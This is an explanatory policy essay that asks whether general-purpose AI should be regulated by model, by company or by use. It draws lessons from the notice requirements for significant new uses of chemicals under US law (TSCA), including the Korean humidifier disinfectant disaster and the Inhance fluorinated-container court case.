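# Regulating new uses rather than new products for general-purpose AI

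## The question: the model, the company or the use

A general-purpose AI model, also called a foundation model, can do many different tasks, and developers can build it into many products. Because its uses vary so widely, lawmakers who want to oversee it must decide whether to regulate the model itself, the company that makes it, or each of its uses. US chemical regulation has involved a similar choice since the 1970s, because one substance can go into many products. It partly addresses this by requiring companies to notify a regulator before they begin certain new uses.

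An advertising agency and a staffing agency might use the same model, the first to draft copy for a shoe campaign and the second to rank applicants for a warehouse job. An error in the copy would give a client a bad slogan or, at worst, a false claim about a shoe, while an error in the ranking could deny someone a job because of their age or surname without their ever finding out why. An inspector who examined only the model would see no difference between the two cases. Examining the uses would make the difference obvious, but the inspector would first have to know that the staffing agency was using the model to rank people.

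### Models, systems, providers and deployers

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the laboratory Answer.AI, explained the basic vocabulary for legislators in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024). Howard described a model as a long list of numbers, called weights, plus a short program that combines those numbers with whatever a user types in. A model does nothing on its own, and an AI system is a model together with the software, instructions and tools that make it usable for some purpose. ChatGPT is a system, and the model inside it was GPT-4o when Howard wrote in June 2024.

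The provider is the company that develops a model or system and supplies it to others. The deployer is the organisation that uses a system in its own work, such as the staffing agency. There may be several companies between them. For example, a software firm can buy access to a model, use it to build an applicant-ranking product and sell that product to the agency. The company that trained the model may never learn what the product does.

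A statute that confuses a model with a system can fail to cover what it was meant to regulate. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the largest AI models, defined an "artificial intelligence model" by outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Howard (2024) reported in *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047* that this wording was written for systems. A newly trained model that only predicts missing words arguably influences nothing until someone connects it to something else, so Howard concluded that the bill failed to cover the models it targeted. A court might have read the definition more generously, but the governor vetoed the bill that September, before any court could interpret it.

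Older AI seldom raised the problem. A January 2024 commentary from the research institute Brookings gives the example of a lending model, which takes fixed inputs, predicts whether an applicant will repay, and can't do unrelated tasks such as drafting emails. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, add that developers often built such tools together with the customer, so both sides knew the use from the start. In practice, a rule about the model was therefore also a rule about its use. This no longer holds for general-purpose models, because the same model can be put to many different uses.

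### Hazard and exposure

Chemical regulators have long dealt with that gap. *Assessing Risk*, an archived guidance page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), summarizes the agency's approach to new chemicals as "Hazard x Exposure = Risk". Hazard is the harm a substance can do, and exposure is how much of it reaches people or the environment, and by what route. A mildly toxic compound that people spray in every kitchen may therefore pose more risk than a very toxic one that never leaves a sealed vessel. EPA must also evaluate both hazard and exposure for chemicals already on the market, under the "conditions of use", meaning the circumstances in which people make, use and dispose of the substance.

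A disinfectant sold in South Korea shows that a product's danger can depend on how it is used. In December 1996 a company notified polyhexamethylene guanidine phosphate (PHMG) to the environment ministry as an antimicrobial for carpets, and in 1997 the ministry classified it as non-hazardous. PHMG also went into products that households added to humidifier water, and people breathed it in as a fine mist. By March 2025 the ministry had confirmed 5,861 cases of poisoning by humidifier disinfectants, including 1,335 deaths, according to Park, Zoh and colleagues in *Roots of the Large-Scale Household Humidifier Disinfectant Poisoning Tragedy*. PHMG accounted for most of the victims.

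Song, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Disruption of Membrane Integrity as a Molecular Initiating Event*, explained why the route of exposure mattered so much. PHMG carries a positive charge and tears cell membranes on direct contact. Food in the stomach, the outer layer of the skin and proteins in the blood all hinder that contact, but the fluid that lines the lungs contains very little protein. An oral dose of 450 milligrams per kilogram of body weight kills half of a group of mice, while 3 milligrams through the windpipe killed all of them. In the team's own experiment, 0.9 milligrams through the windpipe inflamed and scarred the lungs, while eight times that dose injected into a vein left them unharmed.

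Even "for use in humidifiers" would have been too broad a description. South Korea is believed to be the only country where people added these disinfectants to the water for long periods, according to *Relationship between Exposure to Household Humidifier Disinfectants and Risk of Lung Injury*, a Korean study of affected families. Elsewhere, people cleaned the tank with them and then poured them out. Both practices used the same substance in the same appliance, but only adding it to the water released the chemical into the bedroom air.

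Korean law did not require a fresh assessment when a chemical's use changed. Park and colleagues contrast this with the United States and the European Union, which both had rules on changed uses by 1996, though the US significant new use rule covers only uses that EPA has named. In February 2024 the Seoul High Court ordered the state to compensate three victims. Asia Business Daily's *Seoul High Court Recognizes State Liability for Damages in Humidifier Disinfectant Case* reports the court's finding that officials had assessed the chemicals inadequately and then announced the result "as if general safety was guaranteed". The missing rule was only one of several failings that Park and colleagues list. The ministry seems to have relied on the company's paperwork even for carpets, and no agency had a working system for detecting poisonings. A notice about humidifiers might have changed nothing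 if the same officials had handled it in the same way.

For an AI model, the nearest thing to hazard is what it can do and how it tends to fail. Exposure would be whom the system affects, how many of them, how much depends on the result and whether a person checks it. Neither has a unit of measurement. The hazard can also change. Howard describes a modified version of the Chinese model Qwen 2, trained further for about 0.03 per cent of the original training time, that gave contrary answers on Taiwan and on the detention of Uyghurs. A carpet maker cannot alter a molecule so easily. In the case of the two agencies, though, the hazard is the same and only the exposure differs.

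### Where the duties can attach

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) sorts AI rules by what triggers them. A use-based rule imposes duties because of what someone does with the technology. The paper's example is Texas's HB 1709, a bill under consideration until March 2025. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments where an AI system made decisions that materially affected access to jobs, loans, insurance and similar goods. A staffing agency that used such a system would have had to write both documents.

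SB 1047 was a model-based rule. It covered models that took more than 10^26 mathematical operations to train, whether customers would use them to write slogans or to rank applicants, and some of its duties applied before training began. An entity-based rule instead covers companies that have a certain property. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a law could cover matters that aren't specific to one model, such as how the company vets its staff.

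Regulating "use" can mean two things, as Dean Ball had pointed out a year earlier in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. A legislature can write rules for AI in particular settings, such as classrooms and police departments, or it can rely on laws against fraud, theft and discrimination that apply whatever tool the offender uses. Ball prefers the second approach, which he calls conduct-level regulation. His example is emotion recognition. The EU AI Act prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety purposes, but a manager may lawfully infer an employee's emotions by looking at their face.

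### The case for regulating uses

The simplest argument for use-based rules is that harm depends on context. *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), a letter by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), Howard compares a model to a word processor or a web browser, whose maker cannot ensure that it is never used for harm. He wants lawmakers to regulate AI in high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Perault's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) makes the comparison with a hammer. The law punishes a person who hits someone with a hammer and has no separate regime for how hammers are made.

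These comparisons are weaker than they seem, because people already know what a hammer can do, but a model's own developer may discover new abilities after release. Ng makes a better case in a second letter, *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, about a ban by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) on fake reviews. A real customer may ask a model for help with an honest review, and a spammer may ask for the same text. Ng doubts that any training could teach a model to tell them apart. The difference is whether the person bought the product, a fact outside the conversation, so the FTC pursues the people who post fake reviews, not the makers of models.

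Wang and colleagues also argue that there is little to say about a general tool in the abstract. The same model can screen tenants, where the worry is discrimination; write children's stories, where it is unsuitable content; draft legal documents, where it is invented citations or leaked confidences; and produce computer code, where it is security holes. A rule for the model itself can cover only what these uses share, mostly technical properties such as size and training compute, which are poor proxies for any particular harm. Tests before release have the same problem. Benchmarks measure general abilities, often through multiple-choice questions, and those scores are only weakly linked to performance in a real job. A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that no certifier can test how a system will behave with a tool that does not exist yet.

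Technical definitions are also easy to evade. Wang and colleagues point to the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which targeted one laboratory technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, and produced crops with commercially useful new traits that the law didn't cover and that may have been as risky or riskier. A rule about the crops themselves, however they were made, would have been harder to evade.

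Another argument for regulating uses is that existing agencies already have the relevant expertise. Diallo (2023), in *The US Must Prioritize Use-Case AI Regulation*, observes that a recommendation algorithm in an investment app is a matter for the Securities and Exchange Commission, while one on a social network falls more naturally to the FTC. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders using AI that they must explain credit denials in detail. It acted under a decades-old equal-credit statute and didn't need a new AI agency. Diallo concedes that jurisdictions overlap and that users may end up with weaker protection where agencies fail to coordinate.

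Some of the people who make this case have a stake in it. Perault wrote for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and stands to gain if developers carry fewer duties. Howard and Ng build AI businesses. The view also has support outside industry. Wang and colleagues are mostly university researchers, though one works at Microsoft, and Alex Engler was at Brookings when he urged the EU to focus on high-risk deployment over model type in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (2022). Supporters want different things, however. Perault mainly asks prosecutors to enforce existing law after someone has done wrong. Howard wants rules for dangerous fields, and Wang and colleagues would also allow technical rules for the model in narrow circumstances, such as catastrophic risk. A duty to give notice before a new use goes well beyond anything Perault asks for.

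### The objection that use-based rules reach everyone

Few companies train the most capable models, while millions use them. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, whom Ball quotes, wrote that regulating by use "often results in a far broader regulatory scope" than regulating the technology. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz went further, arguing that to regulate use, the state must check everyone's use of everything, which leads naturally to universal surveillance. Ball called this a misunderstanding, saying that neither Ball nor the AI researcher Yann LeCun was advocating rules for each use of AI, and that the conduct rules Ball prefers would not require regulators to police every use. Hammond answered that the EU example had just illustrated the point about breadth.

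HB 1709 gives the complaint some support. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill's definition of a decision included small steps toward a larger one. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment because an algorithm chose who saw the post. An employer who drafted the job description with a language model might conceivably have needed one too. Their example is a small business, which fits badly with the bill's exemption for small businesses that only use AI, but a larger firm would have faced the question. Much of this is a drafting fault, since a statute could cover ranking applicants without covering job descriptions. But a narrower list of covered uses requires legislators to foresee more, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that they can foresee the uses of such a general technology.

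Mowshowitz's fear of surveillance is exaggerated for laws that work after the event. Employment discrimination law covers a vast number of employers without inspecting every office, because people who suffer discrimination complain and sue. When a duty applies before a use begins, nobody has yet been harmed and can complain, so the regulator must learn of the use from the deployer or from the provider's records. Brookings notes that only the model companies hold logs broad enough to show how people use their products, that sorting these logs without invading privacy would take care, and that surveys would miss malicious or embarrassing uses. Even within hiring, employers may screen applications or summarise interview notes, applicants may write cover letters, and former managers may draft references. The advertising agency could start ranking its own job applicants just by typing a different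 instruction, without buying anything new or any outsider noticing.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead place the main duties on the largest developers, because a user can rarely detect a dangerous tendency that arose in training. Jérémie Harris told Canada's parliament that some risks "irreducibly, come from the model", in testimony recorded by openparliament.ca. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can settle a safety question about a model without its context. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it.

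## How US law requires notice before a significant new use

Since 1976, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) has required companies to notify EPA before they begin certain uses of a chemical. The requirement is in section 5, which Congress partly rewrote in 2016, and depends on whether the chemical is new or existing.

### New and existing chemicals

EPA keeps a list called the TSCA Inventory. A chemical that isn't on the list counts as new, and a company that wants to make or import it must send EPA a premanufacture notice (PMN) and wait for a decision. The company also reports when production starts, and EPA adds the chemical to the Inventory. It then counts as an existing chemical, which any other company may make without a PMN. When EPA compiled the first Inventory in 1979, it included about 62,000 substances already on the market without reviewing them.

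EPA can restrict an existing chemical under section 6 of the Act, but it must usually complete a formal evaluation and find an unreasonable risk first, which takes years. EPA finished evaluating the solvent 1-bromopropane in August 2020, proposed restrictions in August 2024 and still had no final rule in June 2026, according to *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), a survey by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

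A significant new use rule (SNUR) is easier to justify because EPA does not have to show that the use is dangerous. EPA's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances (26-2)* (2026), a proposal about battery materials, describes a SNUR as a notification requirement, not a determination of risk. EPA determines the risk later, and only if a company files a notice.

### What counts as a significant new use

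The Act names four factors that EPA must consider before it designates a use. According to EPA's *Actions under TSCA Section 5*, they are:

- the volume of the chemical that companies are likely to make and process
- how far the use changes the type or form of exposure, for people or the environment
- how far the use makes exposure greater or longer
- the ways in which companies can be expected to make, process, distribute and dispose of the chemical

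EPA must also weigh any other relevant factor, including toxicity, but the four listed factors are mostly about exposure. For example, moving the disinfectant PHMG from carpets to humidifiers would have counted as a change in the form of exposure. The Act sets no weights or thresholds for the factors, so EPA has considerable discretion.

"Use" also has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. The first chemical in EPA's *Significant New Use Rules on Certain Chemical Substances (25-2.5e)* (2026), a final rule on 35 chemicals, is a flame retardant for plastics. Using it for any other purpose is a significant new use. So is making it in the United States, because the company that notified EPA only imports it. It is also a significant new use if workers who may inhale the chemical don't wear a respirator that cuts the concentration they breathe to a thousandth. A factory could therefore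 begin a "new use" by taking away the respirators, even if its product and customers stayed the same.

EPA designates significant new uses by regulation. It publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, takes comments, answers them and publishes a final rule. EPA cannot designate a use that is already under way, so a company has a reason to begin the use as soon as it reads the proposal and then argue that the use is no longer new.

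To prevent this, EPA sets a cutoff date, which since 1990 has normally been the day it publishes the proposal. Suppose that day is 3 November. If a company was already engaged in the use and still is when the final rule appears, the use is ongoing and EPA leaves it out of the rule. A company that starts on 4 November may continue until the rule takes effect, but must then stop, file a notice and wait for EPA's decision before starting again.

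The cutoff does not help with a harmful use that began before EPA noticed it, a problem that led to litigation over fluorinated plastic containers. EPA's evidence that a use has not yet started can also be weak. In the battery proposal, EPA reasoned that other companies were unlikely to be using the chemicals because its orders already restricted the companies that had notified it and the chemicals' identities were confidential. That inference is plausible for a newly invented substance but would be poor for a common solvent.

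### The notice and EPA's decision

A company that wants to begin a designated use must send EPA a significant new use notice (SNUN) at least 90 days beforehand. It generally doesn't have to run new tests. It submits the information it has and describes anything else it knows or could reasonably find out. But EPA warns that a notice without test data is more likely to lead to restrictions.

The agency must then reach one of three findings, without considering costs:

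- **The use presents an unreasonable risk.** EPA must limit or prohibit it, under section 5(f).
- **The use may present an unreasonable risk, or EPA has too little information to judge.** EPA must issue an order under section 5(e). The same applies if companies will make the chemical in substantial quantities and a lot of it will reach people or the environment.
- **The use is not likely to present an unreasonable risk.** The company may go ahead, and EPA publishes its reasons.

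Most section 5(e) orders are consent orders, which EPA negotiates with the company. According to EPA, the usual terms are protective equipment, exposure limits for workers, warning labels, restrictions on use and releases, record-keeping, and testing once production reaches a certain volume or after a certain time. The same three findings apply to PMNs for new chemicals.

EPA may extend the 90 days to 180. If it misses the deadline, it must in most cases refund the fee, but the company still may not begin. The bar on beginning without EPA's decision was a large change in 2016. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency made risk determinations on only about 20 per cent of submissions under the old law. It "dropped" the other 80 per cent from review, and those chemicals could go to market. An overworked EPA now delays chemicals instead of letting them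 through.

### Why most SNURs follow an order

A consent order binds only the company that signed it. Suppose one company signs an order that forbids releases to water and then starts production. EPA adds the chemical to the Inventory, and a competitor may now make it without sending a PMN or signing an order. The company that went through the review would be at a disadvantage, and its order would not stop the competitor from releasing the chemical to water.

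EPA therefore normally follows an order with a SNUR that designates any departure from the order's terms as a significant new use. The competitor can make the chemical under the same conditions or file a SNUN and ask for different ones. Since 2016 the Act has required EPA, within 90 days of an order, to either start such a rulemaking or explain why it won't.

The two cathode materials in the battery proposal were still under their first review and not yet on the Inventory, so every company that wanted to make them had to send its own PMN. EPA lists seven notices for one material and five for the other, the earliest from fiscal year 2023. It signed two orders for each material in March and April 2026, and on 24 April it proposed SNURs to extend the orders' terms to everyone. Companies whose orders were still unsigned could sign them and work under those orders.

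EPA also issues SNURs after it has found a chemical "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk. These rules cover circumstances outside the review that could be risky. For some years EPA relied on them heavily, reviewing the use the company intended, putting other foreseeable uses into a SNUR, and clearing the chemical without an order. In March 2021 it announced that it would stop clearing chemicals this way because the Act required it to review foreseeable uses as well as intended ones.

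### Who must file

Companies that make, import or process the chemical must file the notice. Under TSCA, processing a chemical means preparing it for distribution after manufacture, for example by blending it into a degreaser. A garage that buys the degreaser to clean engines is only a user, so section 5 does not require it to file.

Under 40 CFR 721.5, a company that sells a chemical covered by a significant new use rule (SNUR) must file a significant new use notice (SNUN) itself unless it can document, for each customer, that it told the customer in writing which rule applies, that the customer already knew, or that the customer is unable to carry out the new use. The company must still file if it knows at the time of sale that a customer intends the new use and won't file.

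If a supplier learns after a sale that the customer is engaging in a significant new use, it must stop supplying that customer and file a notice, unless it writes to the customer and to EPA's enforcement staff within 15 working days. The customer then has another 15 working days to give written assurance that it will not engage in the use. If the supplier learns that the customer has broken that promise, it must immediately stop supplying the customer and tell EPA.

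These duties depend on what the supplier knows, and a supplier who asks few questions may learn little. But SNURs usually require companies to record the names and addresses of their direct customers, so an inspector can trace the chemical at least one step down the supply chain.

Trade secrecy makes all this harder, because companies can claim a chemical's identity as confidential, and sometimes the designated use as well. The rule for the flame retardant forbids a concentration above "the confidential percentage," which is given in an order that the public can't read in full. A company that wants to know whether a rule covers its plans must first convince EPA that it genuinely intends to make or process the chemical. EPA advises buyers of a confidential chemical to ask the seller to certify that the buyer's use is not a significant new one. The regulation excuses a processor that can document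 that it knew neither the chemical's identity nor that a SNUR applied.

Canada has a similar system for "significant new activities", and it binds users directly. Section 81 of the Canadian Environmental Protection Act, 1999 forbids anyone to use, manufacture or import a listed substance for such an activity before giving the government the required information and waiting for its assessment. In Canada the garage would have to file, though its owner might not know that. EPA describes two round tables where officials from both countries met companies from across the supply chain, partly to work out how to teach them the rules.

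### Exemptions

The general exemptions in 40 CFR 721.45 cover small quantities for research, approved test marketing, impurities, and chemicals made solely for export. They also cover by-products (substances that result from making something else) if these are only burned as fuel, disposed of as waste, or processed to extract components.

Another exemption covers anyone who imports or processes the chemical as part of an article, meaning a finished object such as a chair. EPA can lift this exemption in a particular SNUR, but since 2016 it has had to find that people could reasonably be exposed to the chemical through the article and that this possible exposure justifies requiring notice.

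EPA's proposal for the cathode materials exempts a finished battery as an article, but the exemption ends as soon as shredding or other processing creates dust. The proposal also requires a label that warns recyclers of the restrictions. The draft rule for another battery chemical, 2,2-difluoroethyl acetate, contained similar language about shredding, but EPA removed it from the final rule of May 2026 because it did not appear in the order on which the rule was based. A recycler's duties can therefore depend on what EPA and a manufacturer wrote into an order years earlier.

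### One chemical from notice to rule

The same final rule covers trigonelline, whose formal name is "pyridinium, 3-carboxy-1-methyl-, inner salt". It occurs naturally in coffee beans, but TSCA does not apply to food. A company wanted to add it to the baths in which factories coat iron parts with a zinc-nickel alloy to protect them from corrosion. The additive makes the coating shinier.

The number of the company's PMN, P-21-215, dates it to fiscal year 2021. EPA compared the chemical with similar ones and identified concerns about eye and airway irritation, reproductive and developmental effects, and "niacin flush", a reddening of the skin known from high doses of vitamin B3. It predicted harm to aquatic life above 770 parts per billion. It concluded that the information was insufficient and that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk. The resulting order took effect on 22 January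 2025, more than three years after the company filed.

The order requires protective equipment where the chemical could touch the skin, and a programme of labels and safety information. It forbids use in consumer products, any activity that leads to inhalation, and releases that would raise the chemical's concentration in surface water above 770 parts per billion. For a stream that carries 50 million litres a day, that limit equals 38.5 kilograms of the chemical a day.

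EPA proposed the matching SNUR on 3 November 2025, 285 days after the order took effect, and set that day as the cutoff for ongoing uses. It published the final rule on 29 May 2026, which took effect on 28 July. The rule treats any use that departs from a condition in the order as a significant new use. For instance, the order forbids the company to put the chemical in consumer products, and the SNUR requires notice from anyone else who wants to do so. The SNUR doesn't mention electroplating, so another company could use the chemical in a quite different industrial product without notice, as long as it met the conditions on exposure.

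Suppose a second company wants to sell a kit for plating bicycle parts at home. Because the kit is a consumer product, the company must file a significant new use notice (SNUN). EPA estimates the total cost at about $45,000 for a large business and $14,500 for a small one. The fee is $37,000 for the large business and $6,480 for the small one. The remaining $8,000 or so covers preparing the notice, which takes an estimated 30 to 170 hours. These figures exclude laboratory tests and the cost of waiting. Beveridge & Diamond expected the fees to rise in October 2026 if Congress renewed EPA's power to charge them.

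EPA might allow the kit, allow it with restrictions or prohibit it. Permission would cover only the company that filed. EPA's *Filing a Significant New Use Notice (SNUN) under TSCA* explains that other manufacturers and processors, including the company's own customers, must file their own notices until EPA amends the SNUR. A manufacturer and its customers can avoid some of these separate notices by filing jointly. EPA does make such amendments. Its *Modification of Significant New Use Rules of Certain Chemical Substances (23-1M)* (2025) proposed to let companies begin certain uses from earlier notices without notifying EPA again.

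### How many notices EPA receives

EPA writes SNURs in large numbers. In one week of November 2025 it published final rules for 35 chemicals and proposals for 89 more, according to AIHA's *EPA Publishes Multiple Significant New Use Rules* (2025), a bulletin for workplace health specialists. Beveridge & Diamond count 64 final and 56 proposed SNURs in the first half of 2026. All of them concerned chemicals that had come through PMN review, although EPA can also write SNURs for chemicals that have been on the market since before TSCA.

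SNURs cover more than 1,000 chemicals, yet EPA received only 100 SNUNs from companies between June 2016 and 1 April 2025. The table shows the yearly numbers alongside the outcomes of all reviews EPA completed under section 5, most of which began with PMNs. The last column also includes notices companies withdrew and the few uses EPA blocked.

| Fiscal year | SNUNs received | Reviews ending without restrictions | Reviews ending with restrictions | All reviews completed |
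|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | 267 | 79 | 402 |
| 2020 | 7 | 177 | 92 | 319 |
| 2021 | 9 | 79 | 53 | 184 |
| 2022 | 9 | 34 | 83 | 147 |
| 2023 | 23 | 20 | 86 | 145 |
| 2024 | 7 | 40 | 132 | 216 |

The small number of SNUNs has several possible explanations. Companies may be keeping to the conditions because a notice is expensive and slow, in which case the rules work much like permanent restrictions. For many chemicals, perhaps nobody ever wanted the designated use. Or companies may be starting new uses without telling EPA, either deliberately or because they don't know the rules. Only inspections could distinguish these explanations, and EPA did not always inspect even companies under its own orders, as the case of the fluorinated chemical GenX showed.

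EPA does some enforcement. Mondaq's *The Chemical Compound Q2 2026* (2026) describes a complaint that EPA brought against the importer Wego, which includes allegations about significant new use notices. An environmental organisation had already sued Wego over other reporting duties and settled in 2025, so outsiders can sometimes act before the regulator does.

### Delays and restrictions

EPA had 571 section 5 submissions pending on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January, according to Beveridge & Diamond. The firm reports that the agency still misses the 90-day deadline for both PMNs and SNUNs. The American Chemistry Council (2026), an industry group that wants faster reviews, counted only new chemicals. Of the 446 under review in January, 409 had waited more than 90 days and 307 at least a year.

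Some of this waiting is due to the companies. In April 2025, EPA was waiting for the company in 136 of its 427 open notices, either for more information or for a signature on an order. As evidence that EPA has become faster, the law firm Bergeson & Campbell points to 18 decisions on PMNs received in fiscal year 2025, which took less than six months on average, while reviews in general take several years. But a case that begins and ends within one fiscal year can't have lasted more than twelve months, so the comparison is little help in predicting how long the other notices filed that year will take.

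The share of completed reviews that ended without restrictions fell from about two-thirds in 2019 to about one in seven in 2023. The Act did not change between those years, but EPA's interpretation of it did, and the March 2021 policy probably explains much of the fall. In roughly the first half of 2026, Beveridge & Diamond counted only 13 "not likely" findings, two of them for genetically modified microorganisms. In every other completed review, EPA found that the substance or use "may present" an unreasonable risk, which leads to an order and then usually to another SNUR.

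EPA often makes such a finding because data are missing, as with the plating additive, and the restrictions then stay until somebody supplies better evidence. The finding therefore does not mean that most new chemicals are dangerous. EPA rarely refuses a chemical or use outright. From June 2016 to April 2025, it counted 23 cases in which it prohibited a chemical or use or held it back until the company had produced more information. A federal appeals court later vacated nine of those orders.

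### Fees, reform bills and the court challenge

In December 2024 EPA revised its procedures for premanufacture notices (PMNs), significant new use notices (SNUNs) and exemptions, and the changes may shorten reviews a little. ArentFox Schiff's *No Ban, No Problem* summarises the legal challenges that followed. The revised rule lets EPA decide case by case whether persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic chemicals qualify for the low-volume and low-exposure exemptions. Two environmental groups argued that EPA should have excluded all such chemicals. The United Auto Workers union argued that EPA had not properly answered a comment about consent orders. The Ninth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, rejected all the petitions in August 2026, so the revised procedures stand.

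Funding is a more immediate problem. Fees pay for part of EPA's work under TSCA, and its power to collect them was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A temporary spending law extended that power only to 11 December (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). EPA's budget request for 2027 would also cut the equivalent of about 61 full-time staff from its TSCA work.

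Early in 2026, Republican committee members in the House and Senate circulated drafts that would have renewed the fees and changed other parts of the Act. Both chambers held hearings, but Congress put the amendments off as the midterm elections approached. A separate bill from Senator Pete Ricketts would change how EPA evaluates risks but leave the fees alone. A week after the elections, Bergeson & Campbell wrote in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026) that the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but probably wouldn't make larger changes. Democrats, who were unenthusiastic about both drafts, take control of both chambers in January 2027.

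## Fluorinated containers: a harmful use that was not new

SNURs exclude ongoing uses, which decided a 2024 case about Inhance Technologies, a Texas company that had treated plastic containers with fluorine gas since 1983. The treatment turned out to create PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), a family of thousands of man-made chemicals that break down very slowly. EPA tried to stop the treatment as a significant new use, but a federal appeals court ruled that the process could not count as new because Inhance had been using it for forty years.

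### The process and the rule

Inhance applies the gas to the plastic at high temperature, which makes bottles and tanks less permeable to solvents and fuel. According to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024) that the Center for Environmental Health and PEER filed against EPA over the process, the company treats about 200 million containers and other items a year, including pesticide bottles, packaging for household cleaners, petrol cans and fuel tanks for mowers and boats. Beveridge & Diamond, which represented Inhance, adds in *What's New?* that the treatment helps customers meet federal limits on leaks and fuel vapour, and that EPA recommended it in the 1990s.

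Meanwhile, EPA was trying to end the production of one group of long-chain PFAS. The best known of them, PFOA, is a likely human carcinogen for which EPA has found no safe dose. In 2006 the main manufacturers set a goal of eliminating these chemicals from their emissions and products by 2015. To prevent anyone from starting again, EPA proposed a SNUR on 21 January 2015. For some of the chemicals, it covered any use that would not continue beyond that December, and for the rest, any use not already under way. EPA supplemented the proposal in March 2020 and published the final rule on 27 July 2020.

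EPA depended on companies to report ongoing uses, reviewed the claims it received, and exempted only uses that had been reported. Both the proposal and the final rule listed industries that might be affected, including carpet mills, upholstery cleaners and oil refineries. The list was not exhaustive, but it did not mention the fluorination of containers. Inhance reported nothing, and the rule took effect without a legal challenge.

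### PFAS in a mosquito spray

Between August and October 2020, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), one of the two groups, and the Massachusetts environment department tested a mosquito pesticide called Anvil 10+10 and found several PFAS in it, including PFOA. EPA learned of the results in early September, about six weeks after it published the final rule. That December, the agency tested unused containers from the pesticide's distributor and found PFOA in those too, which pointed to the packaging as the source. By March 2021, it had detected eight PFAS in fluorinated containers, at 20 to 50 parts per billion.

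In a later study, EPA filled fluorinated containers with water or methanol and tested the liquids for PFAS over 20 weeks. PFAS leached from the container walls into both liquids, and the total generally rose over time. Weedkiller stored in such a container would therefore keep picking up PFAS until it was used.

The concentrations of PFOA are small, but EPA is concerned about very small doses. The complaint cites six independent studies that found between 0.13 and 4.49 parts per billion of PFOA in liquids from fluorinated containers. In March 2023 EPA estimated that a person could take in 0.03 nanograms per kilogram of body weight every day for life without appreciable risk of harm other than cancer. For a 70-kilogram adult that is 2.1 nanograms a day, about the amount in half a gram of liquid at the highest concentration found. People don't drink floor cleaner, so this comparison is a poor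 guide to any one user's actual dose. EPA was also concerned about repeated small releases, because PFOA accumulates in the body and also reaches people through water, fish and air. Shoppers can't easily avoid the containers because Inhance keeps its customers' names confidential.

On 1 March 2022 EPA sent Inhance a notice of violation, telling it to change the process so that it no longer made these PFAS, or to stop and wait for a review. Inhance did neither. The government sued it in federal court in Pennsylvania on 19 December 2022, and eleven days later the company filed SNUNs for nine PFAS under protest. It argued that its production was not new, that the PFAS were exempt as impurities, and that it had never had fair notice of the rule. It also acknowledged in the SNUNs that PFAS were "an apparently unavoidable aspect" of fluorinating this kind of plastic.

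EPA answered with two orders on 1 December 2023. It found that PFOA and two related chemicals presented an unreasonable risk and prohibited Inhance from making them. It found that the other six might present such a risk and barred their production until the company had done more tests. Since Inhance knew of no way to fluorinate without creating PFAS, the orders amounted to a ban on the process, and the company said they would bankrupt it. The orders were due to take effect in February 2024 but never did, because the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, suspended them on 12 December.

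### Two meanings of "new"

TSCA does not define "new". Inhance took the word in its everyday sense of not previously existing. EPA relied on another meaning, "not previously known", which appeared in dictionaries from the 1970s, when Congress passed the Act. Under EPA's reading, a use was new if the agency had not known about it, and Inhance's process was new because the company had not reported it during the rulemaking.

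The court adopted Inhance's reading and vacated both orders on 21 March 2024. Wilson (2024), in *Inhance Technologies, L.L.C. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, first reasons from the text that Section 5 requires a company to give notice "before" it starts, and a company cannot give 90 days' notice before starting something that began in 1983. Wilson also finds that the factors EPA must consider concern the future, because they refer to "projected" volume and "reasonably anticipated" methods. This argument is weaker, since EPA could project next year's output from an old factory as easily as from a planned one.

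The court also considered the structure of the Act. Wilson explains that section 6 requires EPA to weigh a substance's harm against its benefits and the economic cost of restricting it, while section 5 does not. If EPA could call a process new because the agency had just discovered it, it could use section 5 to shut down an established business without considering that cost.

The Center for Environmental Health and PEER, unlike the court, say that section 6 has excluded costs since 2016. Both descriptions are partly right, because EPA must ignore costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable but must consider them when it chooses the restrictions. An established business therefore does get more protection under section 6, though less than the court implied.

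EPA's reading would also have the odd effect of giving the agency more power to stop existing practices in industries it knew less about. If two factories had run the same process since 1983 and EPA had heard of only one of them, the process would be ongoing at that factory and new at the other.

Wilson's remaining reason was fair notice, the constitutional principle that people must be able to find out what a rule requires before an agency holds them to it. Neither Inhance nor EPA had known that the process created PFAS, and the lists of affected industries did not indicate that the rule applied to Inhance. The court said that a company is not expected to have "extraordinary intuition" or "the aid of a psychic".

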